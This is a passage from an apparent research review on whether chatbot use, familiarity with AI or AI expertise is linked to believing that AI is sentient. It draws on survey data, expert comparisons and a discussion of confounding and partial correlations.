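| Owned an AI or robotic device | 29% | 43% |
| Worked with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Said sentient AI exists | 17% | 11% |
| Said it does not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Were not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Said sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |

Participants in the Prolific sample were more familiar with AI on every measure. More of them thought sentient AI was possible, but fewer believed it exists. They also rated current AI lower on mind and expressed less moral concern for it. These differences alone don't show that familiarity makes people sceptical.

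In the same data, however, individuals with more exposure to AI tended to give higher ratings on mind perception. Pauketat and colleagues used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part that measured differences, such as age or income, can account for and a part that they can't. The Prolific sample averaged 5.0 points lower on mind perception, even though its greater exposure to AI should have put it higher. Something else about people on Prolific, which the survey did not measure, must have more than offset this.

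The decomposition also gives a rough estimate of how strongly exposure is related to each outcome. If exposure is the average of the interaction and media questions, Prolific respondents scored about 0.42 of a step higher than the national sample. Exposure contributed −27.6% of the 4.99-point gap in mind perception, or about 1.38 points in the opposite direction. Dividing 1.38 by 0.42 gives about 3.3 points per step of exposure. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives the figures below.

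| Outcome | Average in national sample | Approximate difference per step of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception of current AI (out of 100) | 45.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral concern for particular kinds of AI | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Concern for how people treat sentient AI (1–7) | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Support for activism on behalf of sentient AI (1–7) | 3.8 | +0.2 |
| Caution about developing sentient AI (1–7) | 4.8 | −0.2 |
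| Perceived threat from AI (1–7) | 4.7 | −0.2 |

These differences are small, and their pattern makes use a less convincing explanation for them. People with more exposure to AI saw more mind in it and cared more about it, but they were also less worried by it and less cautious about developing it. They seem to be people who like AI and would therefore naturally seek out more of it.

The decomposition treated particular experiences with AI as a separate factor. The samples differed greatly on this factor, with more than twice as many Prolific respondents having talked with an AI, but it accounted for only about 0.2 points of mind perception. It mattered more for concern about how people treat sentient AI. But the checklist of experiences also included seeing someone abuse a robot and reading a book about AI ethics or moral status, and people who choose such a book probably already care about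 the subject.

The contrast between the samples also affects the comparison of Replika users with non-users, because Guingrich and Graziano recruited their non-users on Prolific. If Prolific participants were already unusually sceptical in early 2023, a sample of the general public would have rated Replika as more conscious than those non-users did, and the gap with users would have been smaller.

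### Science fiction, values and a petition

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, looked for the psychological roots of moral concern in an online survey of 300 US adults. Their outcomes included mind perception, support for AI rights and donations to charities. Four predictors stood out:

- substratism, or prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material, which went with less concern
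- identifying as a science fiction fan
- techno-animism, the belief that technological objects can have something like a spirit
- positive emotions towards AI, such as admiration and compassion.

How often people used AI was not among the predictors. The closest predictor was affinity for technology, meaning how readily people engage with technology and how positive they feel about it. Pauketat and Anthis made no prediction about its effect, because people who like technology may still think of AI as a tool. It was not one of the strongest predictors.

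Interest in science fiction is another possible explanation of the AIMS findings. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly as science fiction fans were more concerned about how AIs are treated. Fans presumably also read and watch more stories about AI, which would raise their scores on the exposure index. Their answers could produce a correlation between exposure and moral concern even if contact with real AI systems had no effect.

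Spence and colleagues asked 167 students whether they would sign a petition about robot rights, and students with prior experience of robots were more willing to do so. Signing a petition takes more commitment than ticking a box on a questionnaire, so the result suggests that familiarity can go with support for protecting robots as well as with warmer opinions of them. But students who have spent time with robots may have sought them out because they already liked them, and people may react differently to a chatbot than to a robot that moves around a room.

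### Four years of answers

The share of AIMS respondents who said that some existing AI was sentient did not rise between 2021 and the end of 2024. It was 18.1% in 2021, 18.8% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. The share who were not sure was almost the same in 2023 (39.0%) and 2024 (38%), so there is also no sign that large numbers of people moved from "no" to "not sure". If using chatbots made people much more likely to believe in AI sentience, belief should have risen over this period.

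Other answers did change after ChatGPT came out. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 results from 2021 and 2023 and found nine statistically significant changes after correcting for the number of tests. Mind perception rose, especially the belief that current AIs can think analytically. So did moral concern for animal-like companion robots, perceived threat, exposure to AI narratives and the estimated likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years.

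The rise in mind perception may not have lasted. The four ratings from 2021 average 45.5, and the index was 45.6 in the 2024 national sample. The 2024 figure is unweighted, so the comparison is only approximate, but it provides no evidence that people saw more mind in AI at the end of 2024 than before ChatGPT.

General moral concern for sentient AI did not rise as use spread either. Between 2021 and 2023, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect went from 74.9% to 71.1%, and support for legal rights went from 37.2% to 37.7%. Neither change was statistically significant. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI grew from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. People can support a ban because they fear sentient AI or because they don't want anyone to create a being that could suffer, so this trend is hard to interpret as a change in moral concern.

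In the two surveys that used the 100-point consciousness scale, ChatGPT's average rating fell from 25.6 in July 2023 to 21.5 a year later, and the share of people giving it the lowest rating rose from 33% to 43%. A 95% interval for that rise is about 2 to 17 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Colombatto and colleagues considered whether the advice-taking task, which was new in 2024, could have lowered the ratings. Participants who did the task first gave higher ratings (24.2 on average) than those who rated ChatGPT first (18.7), though the evidence for an effect of task order was inconclusive. Those who rated ChatGPT first are the better match for the 2023 participants, who had no such task. Between these two groups, the average fell by about 7 points rather than 4.

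The fall may also reflect differences between the two samples, since online samples matched on age and gender can still differ in other respects, as the Prolific comparison shows. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with the interpretation that the positive correlation in 2023 arose because using ChatGPT leads people to think it conscious. More people were using chatbots by 2024, so the average should have risen if that were true.

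### How large an effect could the surveys have missed?

Rainie and Anderson found that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The figure must have been close to zero in late 2021, before ChatGPT. We can use this growth to estimate how large an effect of use would be compatible with no change in belief.

Suppose that becoming a weekly user changes everyone's chance of saying "yes, sentient AI exists" by the same amount, and that nothing else affects belief. Then:

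change in belief = change in the share of weekly users × effect of becoming a user

If using AI made people 20 percentage points more likely to believe that AI is sentient, the growth in use from about zero to 52% would have raised belief by about 10 points, from 18% to 28%. Among AIMS respondents, belief instead fell by an estimated 1 point or so between 2021 and 2024, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2. Dividing those limits by 0.52 gives an effect of use between about −8 and +4 percentage points. A large uniform effect in either direction therefore looks unlikely, which counts against both the idea that use makes most people sceptical and the idea that it makes most people believers.

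The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the effect is the same for everyone. If 10% of adults took up companion chatbots and became 20 points more likely to believe AI is sentient, while another 40% used general chatbots for practical tasks and became 5 points less likely, the two changes would each shift the national figure by 2 points and cancel out. Such a mixture of effects is plausible because belief is strongly associated with companion chatbot use and only weakly with general chatbot use, although neither association shows that use affects belief.

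Other changes during the same years could also have hidden an effect of use. Chatbots became more fluent and capable, which might have increased belief even among people who rarely used them. If so, use could have made people more sceptical without lowering belief overall. The public also came to see AI as more of a threat between 2021 and 2023, and Pauketat and colleagues found that people who felt more threatened attributed less mind to language models. If feeling threatened makes people less willing to see a mind in AI, this change could have cancelled out an increase in belief due to use.

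Respondents may also have understood the question differently over time. In 2021, a respondent thinking of "robots/AIs" might have pictured Siri or a robot from a film. By 2024, many would have thought of ChatGPT. Identical percentages could reflect judgements about different machines. The totals would also stay the same if equal numbers of people had started and stopped believing in AI sentience. Each wave had a new sample, and only a panel that follows the same people could detect such changes.

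Future surveys of this kind will probably be less useful for measuring how use affects belief. Weekly use increased by only 13 points, from 52% to 65%, so even a 20-point effect on every new weekly user would raise national belief by less than 3 points. Two surveys of 1,000 people each could easily miss a change of that size. What people do with chatbots may now be changing more than how many people use them, and questions about companionship or long personal conversations would be more useful than another count of weekly users.

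Caviola argues for tracking public opinion over time but warns against extrapolating from current views. He thinks opinion could change as soon as a new kind of AI appears, or it could take decades. So although the belief that AI is sentient did not become more common up to 2024, that trend is a poor guide to how people will react to systems with persistent memory, faces and voices.

### The newest figures

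People's views of AI's abilities seem to be changing. Among language model users in the Elon University polls, the share who think AI models are smarter than themselves rose from 49% in early 2025 to 56% in May 2026. Some of that rise may come from new users joining the group rather than existing users changing their minds. Like the higher AIMS ratings for analytical thinking in 2023, it also concerns intelligence and provides little evidence about whether people think AI can feel.

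In a newer survey, Caviola and Ladak asked 1,202 US participants whether future AI could ever become conscious. 45% considered it impossible, 23% thought it possible, and the rest were unsure. Caviola reported the results in an article that Down To Earth republished. The study was still under review when he wrote it.

These participants seem much more sceptical than the national AIMS sample of 2024, in which 25% said that sentient AI could never be possible and 35% said that it could. The difference is not evidence of a trend, because one survey asked about consciousness and the other about sentience, and the samples and answer options may also have differed. The AIMS figure for "never possible" had barely changed from 23.8% in 2023. Repeating the Ladak and Caviola question with the same wording and the same kind of sample would show whether people are becoming more likely to reject the possibility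 of conscious AI.

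## What AI researchers and other experts believe

AI researchers generally know far more about how the systems work than even the heaviest users. The AIMS question about working with AI is too broad to identify them, and most participants in the South Korean survey had low knowledge scores. A survey of people who publish AI research provides better evidence on technical knowledge and professional contact, though it can't separate the two because nearly all of them have both.

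### A survey of AI researchers and the US public

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They knew of no earlier published study that compared the public with AI researchers in general.

Dreksler and colleagues emailed a random selection of AI researchers who had published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal, and offered them the equivalent of $50 to take part. They recruited the public sample on Prolific and matched it to the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

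The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view from which to perceive and feel things. This is a definition of consciousness, but the examples included pleasure and pain, and a system that felt those would also be sentient. Half of each group estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 and would exist in 2034 and 2100. The other half named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both halves also estimated the probability that no AI would ever have subjective experience.

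| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for 2024, median | 1% | 5% |
| Probability for 2024, mean | 12% | 16% |
| Probability for 2034, median | 25% | 30% |
| Probability for 2100, median | 70% | 60% |
| Probability of never, median | 10% | 25% |
| Probability of never, mean | 29% | 37% |

### Beliefs about the systems of 2024

The median respondent in each group thought it very unlikely that any existing AI had subjective experience. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave high probabilities.

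AI researchers gave a mean probability that existing AI systems are sentient 3.8 percentage points lower than the public did, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 7.4 points. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Dreksler and colleagues corrected for the dozens of comparisons they made. AI researchers were probably a little more sceptical than the public, but the evidence is weak.

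The survey also asked about existing systems in another way. Before fully defining subjective experience, it listed eight mental capacities, each with a one-line description. Respondents chose the earliest year in which some AI would be more likely than not to have each capacity: 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, or never. The table shows the answers for six of the eight.

| Capacity | "2024", AI researchers | "2024", public | "Never", AI researchers | "Never", public |
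|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Pleasure, pain and similar states | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Self-awareness | 8% | 11% | 14% | 31% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

AI researchers and the public were about equally likely to think that AI already had subjective experience. But researchers were more likely to think that AI could already feel something like pleasure or pain, by about 5 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 8). That capacity is the closest to sentience, so a survey limited to it would have shown that professional contact with AI is associated with more belief.

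This result may reflect researchers' vocabulary more than their beliefs. AI researchers routinely say that a program "perceives" the objects in a camera image, which could be why so many of them credited AI with perception and awareness. They also train some systems with a numerical score called a reward, and a few may have treated a high reward as a kind of pleasure.

Answers to a later question suggest that some of the 11% didn't hold the view very firmly. When 254 of the AI researchers estimated the probability that an AI able to experience pain and suffering already existed, the median was zero and the mean was 5.0%. If 11% had thought this more likely than not, the mean would have been at least 5.6%, even if everyone else had answered zero. The mismatch is small and could be due to chance, or to people who think AI can feel pleasure but not pain.

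### Beliefs about future systems

Among respondents who named years, the median AI researcher and the median member of the public both thought the probability of AI with subjective experience would reach 50% by 2050.

The groups differed more on whether AI could ever have subjective experience. On average, AI researchers gave a probability that it never will that was 8.4 percentage points lower than the public's, and this difference remained statistically significant after the correction. The gap was wider for emotions. About half of the public said AI would never have them, compared with about a quarter of AI researchers.

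People who work with AI seem more open to the possibility of conscious AI in the future, but their estimates for the present are not clearly higher or lower. The Prolific and national samples in the 2024 AIMS data differed in a similar way. In the sample more familiar with AI, more people thought sentient AI was possible, but fewer thought it already existed.

The forecasts depended more on how the question was asked than on whether AI researchers or members of the public answered it. Some people gave probabilities and others named years, so Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers to make the two formats comparable. For 2034, the median probability was 30% in both groups among people who gave probabilities, but 12% for AI researchers and 15% for the public among people who named years. Comparing experts asked in one way with members of the public asked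 in the other would therefore show a substantial gap that had nothing to do with expertise.

AI researchers expected AI with subjective experience sooner if they used generative AI more often. The median year by which they gave it a 50% probability was 2043 among those who used generative AI more than once a day, 2050 among weekly users and 2088 among those who had tried it once or twice and stopped. Using AI may have led them to expect it sooner, but researchers who expect rapid progress have more reason to try the latest tools. Among the public, use of generative AI did not significantly predict forecasts.

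Both groups also overestimated how likely AI researchers think conscious AI is. On average, the public guessed that the median AI researcher would give a probability of 48% for 2034, and AI researchers guessed 44%. The actual median was 25%. People who defer to what they think AI researchers believe may therefore think conscious AI is more likely than the researchers do.

### What they take as evidence of consciousness

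If technical knowledge gives people a rival explanation for a chatbot's behaviour, AI researchers should be less inclined to treat impressive performance as a sign of experience. Their answers fit that prediction. Dreksler and colleagues listed 13 tasks and asked which of them an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. The public was more likely to say "yes" for every task:

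- 68% of the public and 43% of AI researchers said that an AI would need it to serve as a therapist.
- 61% and 33% said so for acting as a fair judge.
- 56% and 34% said so for writing a complex book.
- 31% and 21% said so for chatting convincingly online.

Another possible explanation is that AI researchers were more confident that AI would soon be able to do these jobs. Someone who expects an AI therapist in five years and doesn't expect it to feel anything has to conclude that therapy doesn't require feeling.

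AI researchers also put less weight than the public does on what an AI says about itself. When asked whose opinions matter in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, 34% of researchers rated the system's own opinion as very or extremely important, compared with 48% of the public. This matters because a chatbot's statements about its inner life are some of the only evidence its users have.

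The two groups differed only slightly in their scepticism about existing AI, though we might expect AI researchers to be much more sceptical because they have a rival explanation for its behaviour and put less trust in what a system says about itself. Perhaps few people in either group had reached their view by reasoning from AI's performance. Or something else about AI researchers may make them more open to conscious AI, offsetting their scepticism about behaviour as evidence.

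### Moral concern and protection

AI researchers and the public were split in almost the same way over protecting conscious AI. Among researchers, 46% agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for their own sake, and 30% disagreed. Among the public, 43% agreed and 32% disagreed. In both groups, 91% supported protecting animals.

The groups disagreed more about AI without subjective experience: 22% of the public wanted society to protect its welfare, compared with 12% of AI researchers. AI researchers seem to tie moral concern more closely to the capacity to feel. Asked to rate reasons for moral consideration from 0 to 4, both groups rated pleasure and pain close to 3, but AI researchers rated intelligence 1.6 on average, compared with the public's 2.3. If AI becomes more intelligent without seeming to feel any more, the public's concern for it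 may therefore grow more than AI researchers' concern.

Dreksler and colleagues also ran an experiment within the survey. Respondents imagined working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some also read that the company had no safeguards to make negative or painful experiences less likely. This information lowered average support for the project, rated from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), from 0.52 to −0.60 among AI researchers and from 0.04 to −0.70 among the public. Without this information, AI researchers were more favourable to the project than the public, but they reacted to possible suffering at least as strongly.

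Only 17% of AI researchers agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, compared with 41% of the public. Part of that gap may come from professional interest, since a ban could restrict the researchers' own field. Different views of the danger could also contribute, as 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46% of AI researchers.

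Within the public sample, people who used generative AI more often were more likely to agree that an AI with subjective experience should receive legal protection, respect and care. They were also more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses and of AI without subjective experience. Because businesses don't have subjective experience, this looks more like general goodwill towards technology and commerce, or a habit of agreeing with survey statements, than a belief about minds. These analyses were exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests.

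### Who answered the survey

Only 6.2% of the AI researchers who received the invitation took part. People interested in AI consciousness are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Dreksler and colleagues described the survey in the invitation only as being about AI. Paying participants may also have attracted people with no particular interest in the subject.

These precautions help, but the sample could still be skewed. It excludes anyone who left without answering the first question, which was about what consciousness, sentience or agency requires. AI researchers who think the subject is silly may have closed the page at that point.

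A low response rate leaves room for large errors. If only 5% of the AI researchers who did not take part would have said that AI already has subjective experience, the true figure for everyone invited would be about 6%, not 17%. There's no evidence that respondents and nonrespondents differ this much, but the survey alone can't rule it out.

The public sample came from Prolific, whose participants were more sceptical than the national AIMS panel later in 2024. If the difference was as large in May, when the sample was surveyed, a more typical sample of Americans would have given higher probabilities for existing AI, and the gap between the public and AI researchers would have been somewhat wider.

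The AI researchers also came from across the field, so only some of them would have worked on language models, and 78% worked in universities. Dreksler and colleagues suggest separately surveying the people who develop the most advanced systems. They work most closely with the chatbots that the public is judging, and may also have the largest financial stake in the answer.

### Philosophers and consciousness scientists

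AI researchers may not be the right experts to ask, because someone can know exactly how a language model computes its next word without having studied any theory of consciousness. Caviola lists consciousness researchers, philosophers, AI scientists and neuroscientists as candidates and treats the choice between them as an open problem.

AI researchers and philosophers may have different things in mind when they answer a question about "conscious AI". Philosophers often treat consciousness and subjective experience as the same thing, but only 53% of AI researchers said that consciousness requires subjective experience, about the same as the public's 51%. Far more AI researchers (79%) said that it requires self-awareness. Technical training evidently does not teach people to use the word "consciousness" as philosophers do.

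Dreksler and colleagues say their main result broadly matches earlier surveys of other experts, including the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, Francken and colleagues' 2022 survey of academics about consciousness science, and Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey of expert forecasts about digital minds. The experts in each survey thought that existing AI was unlikely to be conscious but that future AI could be.

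This agreement is some evidence that the view does not depend on working in AI, since most philosophers have neither the training nor the career interests of AI researchers. But the agreement is very loose, because a group that gives future conscious AI a 10% chance and one that gives it 90% both count as thinking it possible.

Specialists in digital minds are also a self-selected group, however carefully a survey recruits them. Few people would devote their career to digital minds if they were sure that such minds could never exist, so a high level of belief among these specialists would partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

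### Blake Lemoine and Richard Dawkins

Lemoine, the Google engineer who argued in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, had technical expertise and close contact with the system. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that his conversations with LaMDA may have confirmed what he already believed. In one of them, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A language model tends to continue a conversation in the direction already set, so agreement with a question like that is very weak evidence of sentience.

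Reinecke and colleagues illustrate how expectations can shape what people perceive with an experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which people looked for other beings in a virtual forest. The experimenters told some participants that the chance of meeting one was 95% and others that it was 5%, but the forest was empty. People who expected to meet another being reported seeing more of them, and their expectations had a larger effect than whether the forest was clear or misty. If something similar happens with chatbots, two engineers with the same technical knowledge could form opposite impressions of the same system.

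Richard Dawkins found Claude and ChatGPT "conscious-like" after long conversations with them, according to Celeste Labuschagne, a lecturer quoted in *To be or not to be, that is the AI question* (Mawson, 2026). His case is harder to assess because this is a second-hand summary, and "conscious-like" is a weaker claim than "conscious". Dawkins is an evolutionary biologist, so his case is better evidence about long use by a highly educated person than about technical knowledge of AI.

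Senior people in the AI industry have also differed in public. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 post in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote that large neural networks might be slightly conscious. They also quote Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who in 2025 called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Sutskever was speculating about whether the networks are conscious while Suleyman was objecting to a field of research. Still, they show that holding a senior job in AI doesn't determine what a person says about the issue.

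These cases can't show how common the belief is among experts, because engineers who see no sign of sentience in a chatbot don't make the news.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the effect of working on AI

The AI researchers in the 2024 survey differed from the public in many ways besides their work.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85% | 48% |
| Aged 26 to 35 | 60% | 19% |
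| Originally from North America | 15% | 92% |
| Not at all religious | 61% | 33% |
| Use generative AI at least once a day | 54% | 19% |

Any of these differences could affect beliefs about AI. For example, the public sample was much more religious, and people who believe that minds depend on an immaterial soul may be more likely to say that AI will never have subjective experience. If so, some of the gap in the "never" answers would be due to religious belief rather than familiarity with AI.

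Age, gender, religiosity and political views did not significantly predict when members of the public expected AI with subjective experience to become more likely than not. A similar analysis of the "never" answers would be more informative, because AI researchers and the public already agreed on timing. Other researchers will not be able to adjust for the AI researchers' demographics, because Dreksler and colleagues are removing that information from the shared data to protect respondents' anonymity.

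Adjusting for age or religion also wouldn't account for self-selection into AI work. Someone who thinks of the mind as a kind of computation has reason both to find AI fascinating and to think a computer could be conscious. They might have been open to the idea of conscious AI at 18, years before writing any machine-learning code.

Professional interests could influence AI researchers' answers in either direction. Some researchers have the economic incentive to deny AI sentience that Caviola describes for developers, but the idea that they might be creating new minds makes their work seem more important. Either motive is hard to detect in a survey, especially if respondents are unaware of it.

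The small difference between the groups on existing AI is no easier to interpret than the larger one on future AI. Suppose that people who go into AI research start out 10 percentage points more likely than others to think that existing AI is conscious, and that learning how the systems work then makes them 10 points less likely to think so. A survey would find no gap between the groups, even though technical training had a large effect.

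Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the US public whether they had any formal education or work experience relating to AI, so it should be possible to compare those who did with those who didn't. Both groups would be Americans recruited in the same way, but people who chose to get AI experience might still differ from the others in other ways.

A better study would follow the same people over time. Researchers could survey students before and after a degree in machine learning, and do the same with students in a field such as civil engineering. If the two groups held different views at the start, that would be evidence of self-selection. If the machine-learning students' views then changed in a way that the other students' views did not, their training would be a more plausible cause.

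## Why a correlation between use and belief may mislead

Self-selection is a problem for surveys of chatbot users as well as surveys of AI researchers. Suppose a survey respondent says that she talks to a Replika chatbot every evening and that it is probably conscious. Her answers strengthen the correlation between use and belief, but there are at least four possible reasons for them:

- Use raises belief. She had no opinion about AI consciousness when she downloaded Replika, and months of conversation persuaded her.
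- Belief raises use. She already thought that AI could feel, and she downloaded Replika because she wanted a companion that could.
- A third factor raises both. She has always talked to her car and her houseplants, which made her more likely to try Replika and more likely to think it conscious.
- The correlation comes from how people answer surveys. She has never used Replika, and she ticked high answers to finish the questionnaire quickly.

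Several of these explanations can be true of the same sample. If use raises belief, the spread of companion chatbots should create more believers, but if the correlation comes entirely from the other three explanations, giving chatbots to more people wouldn't change what anyone believes.

### Belief as a reason for use

Among people who had never used Replika, those who thought it more conscious also expected more benefit from a relationship with it. The direction of causation is unclear here too, since people who like the idea of an AI companion might talk themselves into thinking it is conscious.

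An experiment can avoid this problem by changing what people believe. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs and a museum to talk to a Replika chatbot called Jackie for 15 minutes. Beforehand, participants read one of two randomly assigned descriptions. One presented Jackie as having a "deep mind and emotion", and the other as a program that simulates warmth without having either.

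Participants were generally sceptical of Jackie as a companion. Those who read that it had a mind were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with it, but no less sceptical that a relationship with it could be inspiring or fulfilling. So believing that a chatbot has a mind can make it more appealing in at least one respect. But the experiment measured how participants rated Jackie as a possible companion, not how often they used it, so it supports only part of the explanation that belief raises use.

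Before the conversation, Banks and Li also asked participants about AI in general. Participants who attributed more experience to AI saw more potential for feeling in step with Jackie, while those who attributed more agency saw more potential for an inspiring or fulfilling relationship. People could therefore be drawn to a companion chatbot because they think it is clever, even if they don't think it feels anything.

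*Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* treats mind perception as an influence on whether students turn to AI for emotional support. But it acknowledges that loneliness or depression could have led the students to see more mind in chatbots, making the chatbots seem more attractive. Belief would then still lead to use, but a third factor would have caused the belief.

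### Anthropomorphic tendency

A confounder has to be related to both use and belief. The tendency to anthropomorphize is an obvious candidate because someone who readily sees human qualities in machines has reason both to enjoy a companion chatbot and to think it is conscious.

The evidence linking anthropomorphic tendency to belief is fairly good, although some of it is circular because the standard questionnaire for this tendency asks about robots and computers. The evidence linking it to use is more indirect. In the robot pet study, people with a stronger tendency were somewhat more open to robot companions. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also cites research by Folk and colleagues in which such people felt more socially connected after talking to a chatbot, which presumably makes them more likely to talk to one again.

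A tendency to see minds in nonhuman things could also change how strongly using AI affects belief that it is sentient. Ten conversations might persuade someone with a strong tendency and leave someone else unconvinced. A survey analysis that adjusted for the tendency but reported only a single average effect would miss this difference.

### Loneliness and the desire for company

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Jacobs found in a 2025 thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, that lonelier people rated language models higher on experience but not on agency, and that the relationship depended on people's prior exposure. This difference makes sense if lonely people are looking for company, because a friend has to be able to care about them but doesn't have to be good at planning.

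But loneliness did not predict how much people anthropomorphised a chatbot in a trial that assigned them to use it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They measured anthropomorphism with 22 questions about experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness. Among the 78 people in the chatbot group who completed the trial, loneliness on the first day was almost unrelated to later anthropomorphism of Replika (ρ = 0.03, with a rough 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.25).

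The desire for company was a much better predictor of later anthropomorphism. Guingrich and Graziano asked people how much they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. The correlation was 0.40, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 0.6. In the word-game group it was only 0.07, so people who wanted company were not simply giving higher ratings to everything.

People can be lonely without wanting company. Guingrich and Graziano point out that people who have been lonely for a long time may distrust others and withdraw from them, so they may not be looking for a new companion of any kind.

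Everyone in the chatbot group had the same assignment, and they used Replika on 6.6 days a week on average. The correlation with desire for company therefore can't be explained by people who wanted company choosing to use a chatbot. But nobody rated Replika on the first day, so we can't tell whether people who wanted company would have attributed more to it anyway or were more affected by talking to it.

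Some evidence also suggests that people who lack company go on to use chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Those who felt less socially connected later increased their use of chatbots for companionship.

If desire for company is a confounder, it should matter much less for general chatbots, which most people have other reasons to use.

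### Age and favourability to AI

Age is probably a weaker confounder. Older people in the Polish survey were only slightly more sceptical about ChatGPT. If age correlated at −0.30 with chatbot use and −0.10 with belief (invented numbers), it would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.03 between use and belief, which is the product of the two.

A generally positive view of AI is a stronger candidate explanation for such a correlation. In a 2026 Johns Hopkins poll, 80% of skilled daily users felt positive about AI, compared with 24% of people who had tried it only a few times. A gap that large could produce a sizeable correlation between use and any belief that people who like AI tend to hold.

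Guingrich and Graziano's trial suggests that they may tend to think AI is conscious, though this is less certain. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers searched 29 characteristics recorded on the first day for the best predictors of anthropomorphism. They used two statistical methods, and both selected the same four characteristics. The desire for company, the belief that AI has agency, and personally positive attitudes towards AI predicted more anthropomorphism, while worries about AI's effects on society predicted less.

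The search probably overstated how well these characteristics predict anthropomorphism. One method kept 20 predictors for 78 people and explained 75% of the variation. The more cautious method kept six and explained 35%. With about one predictor for every four people, some will appear to predict anthropomorphism by chance. Still, people's attitudes on the first day were among the most consistent predictors of what they thought of Replika weeks later.

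Using AI could also make people view it more favourably. People who become skilled at using a chatbot get better answers from it, so they have more reason to like it. The Johns Hopkins figures can't show how much of the gap existed before people started using AI.

A third factor behind both use and belief could be the way a system is presented, rather than a personal trait. As its title indicates, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) links presentation to beliefs about a system's mind. An advertisement for an AI friend might therefore lead someone both to download the app and to believe it is sentient.

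### What adjusting for a confounder does

If researchers have measured a confounder, they can estimate how much correlation would remain among people who have the same level of it. This is called a partial correlation. Write UB for the correlation between use and belief, UD for the correlation between use and some disposition, and BD for the correlation between belief and that disposition. Then:

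partial correlation = (UB − UD × BD) / √[(1 − UD²) × (1 − BD²)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that use and belief correlate at 0.15, and that a disposition to see minds in things correlates at 0.30 with use and 0.40 with belief. The partial correlation between use and belief, controlling for that disposition, is (0.15 − 0.30 × 0.40) / √(0.91 × 0.84), or about 0.03. In a survey of 400 people, a correlation of 0.15 would be statistically significant, but one of 0.03 would be far from significant.

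The adjustment works this well only if the questionnaire measures the disposition accurately. Suppose that 30% of the variation in people's scores is random error. The disposition would then appear to correlate at only 0.25 with use and 0.33 with belief, and the partial correlation would be about 0.07. The researchers might report that use predicts belief "even after controlling for" the disposition, although measurement error produced half of the remaining correlation.

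We can also use the formula to calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain an observed result. The 2024 association between companion chatbot use and consciousness ratings is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33. To account for all of it, a single disposition would have to correlate at about 0.58 with both use and belief. If it correlated with belief at 0.40, as desire for company did with anthropomorphism in the trial, it would have to correlate with use at more than 0.8, and no trait in these studies comes close to that.

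But several weaker confounders could together account for much of the correlation. Two unrelated dispositions that each correlated at 0.40 with both use and belief would account for 0.32 of the 0.33. Desire for company and general favourability to AI might conceivably be two such dispositions, though 0.40 would be a high correlation between either one and use. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users' traits might help explain their result, but they did not measure anthropomorphic tendency, loneliness or attitudes to AI.

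### Adjusting for a consequence of use

It might seem safest to adjust for everything the survey measured. But that can hide a real effect.

In another example with the same invented numbers, D is attachment to the chatbot. Talking to the chatbot every day makes people attached to it, and attachment makes them more inclined to think it conscious. The partial correlation is again about 0.03, but the original 0.15 was entirely due to use. By comparing only people who are equally attached, the researchers have removed most of the effect they wanted to measure.

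The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so researchers can't tell from a single survey which one applies. They need to know whether D came before use or after it. There is some reason to think attachment comes after use. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites research linking higher chatbot use with greater emotional dependence over time.

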